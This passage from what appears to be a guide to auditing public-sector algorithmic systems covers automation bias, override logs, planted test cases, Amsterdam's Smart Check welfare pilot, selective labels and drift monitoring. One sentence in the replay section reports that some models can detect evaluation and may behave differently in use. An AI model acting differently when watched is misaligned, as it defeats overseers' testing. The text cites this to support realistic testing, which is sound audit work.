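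*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the schools of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says that a protocol existed and that staff needed reminding of it. The court has not yet decided which account is correct. The students seek damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

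An auditor could check whether a displayed probability of 90% is accurate by collecting all alerts with similar figures and counting how many showed a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required staff to notify police. If most of the others also displayed high probabilities, those figures were seriously misleading.

### Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

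Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI, a working model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

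The AI improved the experts' overall performance. But in about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure is mixed. The doubling from 30% to 60% in the benefits example is therefore an assumption the city would have to check.

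The study also measured how far the advice pulled people's estimates. A standard measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI shows 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5, because the expert moved halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. If the true figure is 20%, the expert has also moved from a correct answer to one on the wrong side of the 25% limit. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's number counted almost as much as their own earlier judgement.

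The 7% is easy to misread because it is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. In the benefits example, the 270 false flags that caseworkers uphold are 30% of false flags, 16% of all flags and 2.7% of all applications. An auditor should ask which total a reported error rate is a share of. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert might estimate 24% one day and 27% two weeks later without any advice.

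Larger experiments on human review have produced conflicting results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, so their 45% rejection rate is not evidence that they were catching bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

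Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in US child protection with 4,681 observations. Workers deciding which reports to investigate had support from an algorithm in real time. They shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. This is strong evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together, because the trial measured harm to children and not just agreement with the tool. The paper doesn't give the share of the algorithm's mistakes that workers caught.

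Differences in participants and tasks may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Of the studies in which experts did something close to their real work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. Small studies can miss real effects, so these counts don't show that experts are immune. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the general public. Because results vary this much, the city has to measure automation bias in its own caseworkers rather than rely on a published figure.

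### Reading override logs

Rao and colleagues list human factors as one of six categories of monitoring, but they found that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage. Override logs are the easiest place to start, because most offices already have them. For the benefits tool, clearing a flag counts as an override.

In the benefits example, caseworkers override 670 of 1,700 flags, or 39%, under a normal workload. The rate falls to 24% under time pressure. A manager who saw only this drop might conclude that the tool had improved.

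A low override rate can result from accurate flags or poor review. Suppose caseworkers clear 5% of flags. If 95% of flags are correct, the caseworkers may have judged every one correctly. If the flags are as unreliable as in the city's test, they have cleared at most 85 of the 900 false ones. A high rate can also mislead. Someone who cleared 39% of files at random would match the careful caseworkers' total, but would dismiss about 315 correct flags and uphold about 545 false ones.

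Breaking the logs down by case type helps locate problems. If caseworkers clear 80% of flags on applications without payroll records and 30% of the rest, they have probably noticed that the tool handles missing records badly, and someone should ask them about it. Comparing caseworkers is also informative if the city assigns files at random. If one clears 45% of flags and another clears 5%, they must be applying different standards, though the log doesn't show whose are better. Without random assignment, the difference may mean nothing, for example because the second caseworker specialises in simple cases.

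The auditor can check whether decisions were right by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of flags without seeing the score or the original decision. Rechecking 200 upheld flags would let the auditor estimate the share that were wrong to within about seven percentage points, enough to tell 26% from 42%. The sample should also include cleared flags, or the auditor will miss correct flags that staff dismissed.

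### Planting cases with known answers

A *planted case* is a test file that the auditor puts in the normal queue, already knowing the right answer. The auditor includes both correct and false flags, and prevents any decision on these files from affecting a real household. Staff should know that the office sometimes plants cases, but not which files are planted.

If caseworkers uphold 30 of 100 planted false flags, the true rate for similar files is probably between about 21% and 40%. If they uphold 60, it is probably between 50% and 70%. A hundred cases are therefore enough to distinguish a normal workload from the time-pressure example. But a caseworker who upholds three of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the city shouldn't use such results to judge or discipline individuals.

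Security agencies have run tests with planted threats for years. In 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that airport officers using body scanners had missed hidden threat items 96% of the time at eight airports, according to Defense Daily. That figure covers the scanners and the officers together, so it doesn't separate scanner failures from officer failures. With the benefits tool, the auditor can control what the screen displays and measure the caseworkers separately.

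Planted cases have a known correct answer, but they may not resemble real ones. Invented files can be easier to judge, and staff may spot them by an odd address or a missing history. Old applications with established outcomes are more realistic, provided nobody remembers them. If planted errors arrive too often, staff may become more alert than usual, and the audit will then overstate how well they normally catch errors. The method also works badly where experts disagree about the right answer.

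### Watching the work and comparing screens

An auditor can learn things from watching caseworkers that no log records. In the Kenwood case, someone who had watched staff open alerts on their phones might have noticed that the cancellation was easy to miss. An auditor can also see whether staff copy the tool's reason into their notes without opening the payroll record. But people tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so good work during an observation is weak evidence of how staff work on a busy Friday.

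Interviews are better for finding out why staff hesitate to disagree. The auditor can ask about the last flag a caseworker cleared, how long the paperwork took and what her manager said. People are less reliable judges of how much a score influenced them. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts who felt more confident in their AI-aided answers also relied on the AI more, so a caseworker's confidence is not evidence that she checked the score carefully.

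Langer and colleagues suggest comparing oversight designs in controlled experiments. The city could randomly assign planted files to its present screen or to one that hides the score until the caseworker has recorded her own view. The comparison has to include correct flags, because a screen that makes caseworkers more sceptical may lead them to dismiss those too. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of false flags that caseworkers uphold, the city would need roughly 290 planted false flags per screen. About 40 per screen would be enough to detect a difference as large as 60% versus 30%. A short experiment can't show whether an improvement will last once the new screen becomes routine.

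### Following a correction to everyone it concerns

A reviewer's correct decision helps only if it reaches everyone who might act on the original output. The auditor lists everyone who receives a flag, then everyone they might pass it to, and finds out how each would learn that a caseworker had cleared it. At Kenwood, the local precinct heard about the alert by phone, so a cancellation sent to the original 15 recipients might not have reached the officers heading to the school. The students' lawyers recommend logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers.

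For the benefits tool, the auditor can take 50 cleared flags and check when each household's payment resumed, whether the fraud team still had the flag on its list, and whether a letter accusing the applicant of an error had already gone out. Suppose the payment software collects its list of holds at 6 p.m. and a caseworker clears a flag at 6:05. The override log will show a correct decision, but the household will go without money for at least another day.

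An auditor who traces past cases will find only the routes that those cases took. The auditor can also raise a harmless test flag, cancel it, and measure how long the cancellation takes to reach each known recipient. Neither method will reliably find a screenshot that someone sent privately, so every alert should include directions for checking the current status before acting on it.

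## Testing the whole system under working conditions

An auditor can test the model, the threshold and the caseworkers separately and still miss a fault that appears only when they work together. Suppose the benefits tool scores each day's applications at midnight and the payroll file arrives at six in the morning. Even if the model and the file are both free of errors, the tool will score every application without the latest payroll records. To find such faults, an auditor has to test the assembled system. The auditor should start with safer methods, such as replaying old cases, because pilots, staged releases and randomised comparisons expose real households to the system's mistakes.

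### Replaying recorded cases

In a *replay*, the city runs recorded applications through a copy of the whole system. The applications should enter at the web form, because a replay that starts from the model's stored inputs skips the data feed. Flags should go to a copy of the caseworkers' queue that isn't connected to the payment software.

Comparing two configurations by replay takes little staff time. Suppose the city runs 10,000 recent applications through both the baseline and the live configuration, and 9,700 get the same result. To find out which configuration did better, caseworkers need to check only the other 300, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

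A replay can make the system look better than it is if the records have improved since the original run. A payroll return that was two weeks late in May will be in the database by July, so replaying May's applications in July would not trigger the rule for missing records. The city has to restore each record to what was available on the day the system first processed the application.

Replay also can't show how people would respond to a changed system. If a company replays users' past conversations through a new language model, each user's second message is still a reply to the old model. The company can have the new model write only the next answer in a recorded conversation, but that doesn't show how the whole conversation would have gone. To learn how far to trust replay, an organisation can write down the results it predicts from replay and compare them with what happens after release.

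Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. This is another reason to test with real requests under realistic conditions.

### Running silently beside the existing process

In *silent running*, the system scores each new application as it arrives, but nobody sees the scores and caseworkers carry on as before. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way. Silent running uses current applicants and only the data that have arrived in time, so it would expose the late payroll file. It also shows whether the software can handle the busiest day of the month.

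The city can use the same weeks to compare the tool with its caseworkers. Suppose that, out of 10,000 applications, the tool flags 1,700, caseworkers independently select 1,200, and 700 are on both lists. Applications that both or neither selected affect the two results equally, so the comparison depends on the 1,000 that only the tool flagged and the 500 that only caseworkers selected. Other staff can check a random sample from each group without knowing whether the tool or the caseworkers selected each application.

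Silent running doesn't show what caseworkers would do with a flag. It also means running two processes for several weeks and checking the results. In a hospital or a child protection office, there may be a more serious problem: the system could raise a correct warning that nobody sees. Such an organisation should decide beforehand which warnings are serious enough for someone to pass on.

### Smart Check's tests on past applications

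Amsterdam tested a welfare-screening model called Smart Check, first without consequences for applicants and then in a live pilot. The city wanted the model to replace caseworkers in the first screening of applications, send fewer people for investigation and find more errors among those investigated. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong selection can distress applicants even if they eventually get the money.

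Amsterdam disclosed the code for its welfare fraud algorithm and ran analyses for journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical findings. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the partners' account of the project.

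The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. The city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged.

Whether the model was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model.

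| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third, called the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Even when two groups have equal shares, innocent people in one can be more likely to be flagged than innocent people in the other. If the tool wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, the shares are equal. If 900 people in the first group and 500 in the second have made no mistake, an innocent person's risk is 11% in the first and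 20% in the second.

The original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city then *reweighted* the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same, and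 in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked results for parents. When groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure at once, but a particular correction can sometimes narrow two gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed in this situation.

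### Smart Check's live pilot

A *pilot* lets a system affect real decisions, but only for a limited time or a limited number of people. Amsterdam's pilot ran for some months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the dates). The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to city documents cited in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling. Staff then went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application and decided whether to send it for investigation.

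The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than the old process had, although it was meant to send fewer. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the scores tended to be high. A higher threshold could have prevented the excess investigations, but it might not have corrected the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained.

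Chance may explain part of the difference. If 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 110 wrong flags for women and 90 for men. With numbers this small, women's underlying risk of being wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 6% lower than men's to about 60% higher. The figures also include wrong flags that staff may have cleared with the checklist, so they don't show how many women and men the whole system wrongly investigated.

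Accounts conflict on whether Smart Check did better than caseworkers. The article on the Pulitzer Center site reports that a person reviewed the same applications and that the model was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation found that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, also says that false positives fell.

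Staff may have reviewed only what the model had flagged, and everyone may have compared the results with caseworkers' figures from an earlier period. If so, neither side has strong evidence, because the applicants may have changed in the meantime. Running the model silently on the same applications would have given a fairer comparison. Lighthouse Reports' figures have their own weakness, since the city ran the analyses and could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still carries the pre-pilot claim that the model judges applications better than staff.

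In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". The pilot's manager had wanted to test for about another year. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much was acceptable and how to reduce it. The objection is sound, because the city went back to caseworkers whose selections its own analysis had found biased. Stopping was still defensible, because the model had failed to reduce investigations and the evidence that it had improved anything else was disputed. The result would have been easier to interpret if the city had set limits before the pilot, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups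 and the number of applications needed to measure it.

### Errors in the cases nobody checks

During Smart Check's pilot, applications that the model didn't flag went to ordinary processing, where staff could still refer them for investigation. Most of the applications the city checked thoroughly were therefore ones that the model or staff had picked out. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an organisation learns the right answer only for the cases it chose to investigate.

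Suppose the benefits tool flags 1,700 of 10,000 applications, and caseworkers check every flagged application and find 800 errors. The records of these checks would be the same in both of the following situations.

| | Few missed errors | Many missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the 1,700 flagged applications | 800 | 800 |
| Errors in the 8,300 unflagged applications | 200 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

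Checking the flagged files more carefully wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the other 8,300. The city has to check some of those, chosen at random:

estimated missed errors = unflagged applications × (errors found in the sample ÷ sample size)

If caseworkers check 500 and find 12 errors, the estimate is 8,300 × 12 ÷ 500, or about 200 missed errors, which puts sensitivity at 80%. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 88%. The checks would take 167 hours and are enough to rule out the second situation.

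The sample has to come from all the unflagged applications. Staff may prefer to check those just below the threshold, where errors are more common. In the city's original test, 10% of applications scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 contained an error. Applying that rate to all 8,300 unflagged applications would give an estimate of 830 missed errors, when there were 200. Cases that staff refer because something looks odd are unrepresentative for the same reason.

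Selective labels also affect fairness measures. Amsterdam could calculate its false positive share from checks of flagged applications and the size of each group. The last measure in the Smart Check table also requires the number of unflagged people who needed no investigation. Without a random sample, calculating that number means assuming that ordinary processing caught everyone who did need one.

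A model retrained only on investigated cases may keep sending investigators to the same kinds of people. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that an independent committee that examined Rotterdam's welfare algorithm recommended adding random samples and experts' selections to algorithmic profiling to break such loops. The Dutch education minister went further after journalists found that students with a migration background were checked more often for student-grant fraud. He suspended the algorithm and ordered that students living away from home be checked only by random sample, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

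Random sampling doesn't correct bad judgements by the people who check the sample. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Having two caseworkers judge some of the same files independently would show how often they disagree.

### Releasing in stages

After a successful pilot, the city could introduce the new configuration for 5% of applications, then 20%, 50% and all of them, with a check before each increase. A gradual rollout can reveal faults too rare to appear in a pilot. If a fault affects one application in 2,000, the city has a 22% chance of seeing it among 500 applications and a 99% chance among 10,000. The city still has to recognise the fault, so the random checks should continue at each stage.

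Early stages tend to make human review look better than it will be at full scale. At 5%, the tool produces about 85 flags for every 10,000 applications, and caseworkers have plenty of time for each. At 100%, it produces 1,700, and caseworkers may start to uphold false flags they would have cleared before. The city can test for this early by giving a few caseworkers a full load of flags while the rest continue with the old process.

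A staged release takes more work than an immediate one because the city has to support two configurations for weeks or months. The city also needs a tested way to reverse the change. Restoring the old threshold takes minutes, but the city must also be able to find every household whose payment it stopped under the new one and reopen those cases.

### Randomised comparison

A randomised comparison assigns applications by chance to the new system or the old process. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the system. Grimon and Mills used this design to show that child injuries fell when child protection workers had support from an algorithm. A model test can't provide this evidence, and neither can a comparison with last year, when the economy and the applicants were different.

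The city would choose its main outcome in advance, for example the share of households that wrongly lose money. It would have to measure that outcome the same way for both groups. If it checked for errors only in applications that one process or the other had selected, selective labels would spoil the comparison.

Such trials have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful stops from 3% of households to 2%, the city needs about 3,800 applications in each group. It may need many more if the same caseworkers handle both groups, because what they learn from the tool can change how they treat applications without it. Assigning whole caseworkers to one process or the other avoids this, but one caseworker's decisions resemble each other, so each extra file adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

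1 + (files per caseworker − 1) × correlation between one caseworker's decisions

With 100 files each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, and the city needs roughly 11,400 applications per group.

A city already planning a staged release can save much of this cost by choosing the households for the 50% stage at random. But a trial of a few months will miss slow changes, such as caseworkers losing the habit of checking for themselves, and its result may not hold in another city.

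### Testing on people who did not agree to it

People who apply for welfare can't easily go elsewhere for help. Critics therefore object that pilots use them as test subjects, and that if the system fails, it harms those least able to bear it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and their advocates, made this case in March 2022, arguing that the city's experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After hearing the council's concerns, the city removed age and other variables from the model but went ahead with the experiment.

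Applicants learned about Smart Check from the application form and could refuse to let it process their data. Çapkurt reports that none refused. This is weak evidence of consent, because someone who urgently needs money may skip that part of the form or worry that refusing will look suspicious. It is also unclear whether the city told the people it flagged why the model had selected them.

Defenders of testing can answer that people do not consent to the existing process either. Amsterdam's caseworkers had been selecting the wrong people for years, and the city learned of their bias only because it was building a model. If a city releases a system without a pilot, it runs the same experiment on everyone and records less. This argument is strong for a system already in use, where the auditor can only measure the harm or leave it unmeasured. It is weaker for a new system that nobody has shown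 to be necessary, which is partly why Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, recommended ending Smart Check.

Even a justified test should put as little as possible at risk. The city can keep paying households while it checks their files, and use records it already holds, rather than home visits, for random checks. It should tell people in plain words that a test is under way, offer an ordinary human review to anyone who refuses, and agree beforehand on which results would end the test and how to compensate anyone it harms.

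The people affected should also have a say before the design is settled. Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019 and first presented it to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. By then, the council could get variables removed but could not persuade the city to drop the project.

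## Monitoring for drift and failures after release

The benefits tool goes on scoring applications for years after the pilots and trials end, while applicants' lives, the benefit rules and the city's staff all change. The city has to monitor the tool to learn whether its test results still hold. Monitoring should also catch breakdowns, such as a payroll file that stops arriving. An auditor has to judge whether the city measures the right things and whether anyone acts on the results.

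### Data drift, concept drift and feedback loops

*Data drift* is a change over time in the inputs a system receives. For example, if a delivery company opens a depot in the city, more applicants will have earnings that vary from week to week.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome the system predicts. Suppose the city stops counting overtime pay as income. A $300 gap between declared and payroll earnings used to indicate an error, but now it may be only overtime pay, even though the inputs look the same as before.

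In a *feedback loop*, the system alters the data on which people later judge it. Suppose a hospital's model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would collapse without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the collapses. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model's measured precision is 20% rather than 40% because doctors acted on its alerts. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that an effective model ought to change the world around it, in which case a shift in the data can be a sign of success. An auditor should find out how staff responded to the alerts before treating a fall in correct alerts as a decline in the model's performance.

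### Measuring a shift in scores

Banks commonly watch for data drift with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of cases today with its share in the original data:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the city sets three bands so that 50% of its test applications fall in the low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

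| Score band | Test | This month | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. The city would therefore do nothing, even though the high band has grown by half.

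These cut-offs are conventions. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 work by Lewis and criticise them for ignoring the number of cases. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, note that banks apply the cut-offs without considering the rate of false alarms or missed changes.

The number of cases matters because chance alone moves the shares. If the population has not changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. For three bands, chance produces a product above 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 50 applications, a PSI of 0.063 gives a product of 3.1, which is within the normal range of chance variation. With 100 applications it gives 6.3, just over the limit, and with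 10,000 it gives about 630, which chance can't explain.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effect. With 50 cases spread over ten equal bands, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples even though the population hadn't changed. With 500 cases and a moderate real shift, it almost never reached 0.25. This second result is less serious than it looks, because the true PSI in that simulation was 0.1, well below the cut-off.

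A significance test alone can't replace the cut-offs. With 10,000 applications, a move from 50/30/20 to 51/30/19 is statistically significant, but no caseworker would notice it. Potgieter and colleagues propose that users first decide how far any band may move, say five percentage points, and then test whether the real shift exceeds that. This is a better basis for an audit because the city can explain a five-point limit to a councillor more easily than an index of 0.10. With that limit, the ten-point growth in the high band would call for an investigation.

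Two-sample tests compare old and new data without choosing bands. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* test looks at the share of cases below each possible score and takes the largest gap:

D = largest value of |share below the score now − share below it in the test|

With 10,000 test applications and 1,000 new ones, chance produces a gap above about 4.5 percentage points only 5% of the time. For categories, such as type of employer, a chi-square test compares the counts. The city should run these tests on the important inputs as well as the score, because shifts in two inputs can cancel each other out in the score.

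### Calibration and error rates by group

None of these measures uses outcomes. A calibration check does, by comparing predicted probabilities with what happened. The usual method fits a line:

ln(actual odds) = intercept + slope × ln(predicted odds)

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope falls to 0.7 while the intercept stays at 0, cases with a predicted risk of 90% turn out badly only about 82% of the time, and cases with a predicted risk of 10% do so about 18% of the time. The model still ranks cases in the right order, so its AUROC does not change, but anyone who reads its predictions as probabilities is misled. The benefits tool's raw scores are not probabilities, so the city would have to convert them before this check.

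The intercept and the slope indicate different problems. In a recession, all borrowers may default more often while the model still identifies the riskiest ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore monitors the slope separately by taking each month's total number of defaults as given and using only the information about which loans defaulted.

The city should also calculate error rates for each group:

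gap = false positive rate of one group − false positive rate of the other

In the city's test, the gap between shift-worker households and the others was four percentage points. If the city receives 1,000 applications a week, each group submits about 450 error-free ones. Chance alone can move the weekly gap by about four points either way, so weekly figures would be nearly useless. Over a quarter, the variation due to chance shrinks to about one point.

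*Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models that predicted complications after surgery, using 1.74 million cases from US veterans' hospitals over 11 years. Fairness gaps between groups defined by race and sex changed over time, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers kept updating. Updating sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps, so a city that retrains its model to fix overall accuracy has to check for gaps between groups again.

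### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Suppose the high band grew because a badly worded question raised the share of applications containing an error from 10% to 20%. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it now flags 2,400 of every 10,000 applications, and 67% of the flags are correct, up from 47%. The drift is real, but it has made the flags more reliable, so the city does not need to change the model. It needs more caseworkers and a better question.

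Under the new overtime rule, by contrast, the same applications would get the same scores, so the PSI would be zero. If 300 of the 800 flagged errors are no longer errors, only 29% of the flags are correct. A dashboard that tracked only inputs and scores would show no problem, even though 300 more households in every 10,000 would face a pointless check. The monitoring plan should therefore include rule changes, even though no statistic will reveal them.

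### Five years of a veterans' risk score

The Care Assessment Needs score ranks US veterans in primary care by their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one unchanged version of the score to the records of more than 5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. They counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as several offices of the health service do.

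| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went to hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of these whom the score flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of all veterans classified correctly | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The false positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but among so many people this meant about 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy and AUROC stayed stable, so an auditor who tracked only those metrics would have missed the decline.

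Kolla and colleagues found shifts in 19 inputs, many of them connected with how veterans used health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the decline. The table suggests that the decline came mostly from a drop in the number of cases. The high-risk list always contains a tenth of veterans, and the score still identified 48% of cases, so the drop in cases alone would lower the share of correct flags to about 14.4%, which accounts for almost all of the decline. Flagging fewer veterans might have helped more than building a new model.

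Some of the additional "false positives" may also have been seriously ill. Hospital admissions can fall during a pandemic because sick people stay at home, and admission is then a less reliable measure of who is seriously ill.

Managers who used the score could not see the decline. One quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, fell only from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020. Over the same period, the share of false positives among those who received a visit rose from 61% to 69%. The study covers one health system and one score per person per year, and found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018, so it doesn't show that models decay at a steady rate.

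### Late and missing outcomes

Kolla and colleagues had to wait three months for each outcome. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four systems in one large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| System | Usual wait for the outcome | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
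|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to worsen before the ability to rank patients does. The ward and sepsis systems fit this pattern well. The scan system fits it less well, since its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months.

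Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, weeks before it knows the outcomes. But the study covers only four systems and does not establish that restoring the inputs would restore calibration.

Late outcomes can also cause false alarms. Suppose caseworkers close simple files first. After one week they have closed 85 of 170 flagged files and found 25 errors, or 29%. After eight weeks they have closed all 170 and found 80 errors, or 47%, the same rate as in the test. A manager who compared the first week's 29% with the test's 47% would wrongly conclude that performance had collapsed. The city should compare groups of files at the same age.

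Some outcomes stay unknown because nobody checks the case. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that issue reports on apparently normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays, and warns against relying on reports of harm because such reports are rare for medical devices. For the benefits tool, random checks of unflagged applications serve the same purpose.

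### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the city runs a significance test every week at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

if the weekly results are independent. The city could use a stricter level of about 0.1% a week, which keeps the yearly risk near 5%, but the same problem returns in the second year. As Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out, any ordinary test that someone repeats indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

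*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this. Their guarantee holds however often people look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. Timans and colleagues build one as a series of bets against the claim that the system is within its limit. Suppose the city accepts that up to 10% of the language model's letter summaries omit an important fact, and staff compare randomly chosen summaries with the letters. The city starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each check by

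1 + λ × (z − 0.10)

Here z is 1 if the summary omits an important fact and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the city must choose before seeing the result. With λ = 1, each good summary multiplies the stake by 0.9 and each faulty one by 1.9. If exactly 10% are faulty, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The city can therefore raise the alarm at 20 and check as often as it likes, and the total risk of a false alarm will be at most 5%.

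This makes the alarm slower to go off. If the share of faulty summaries doubles to 20%, the alarm takes roughly 70 checks, or three to four weeks at 20 checks a week. If the share rises only to 12%, the city needs a smaller bet and about 1,400 checks.

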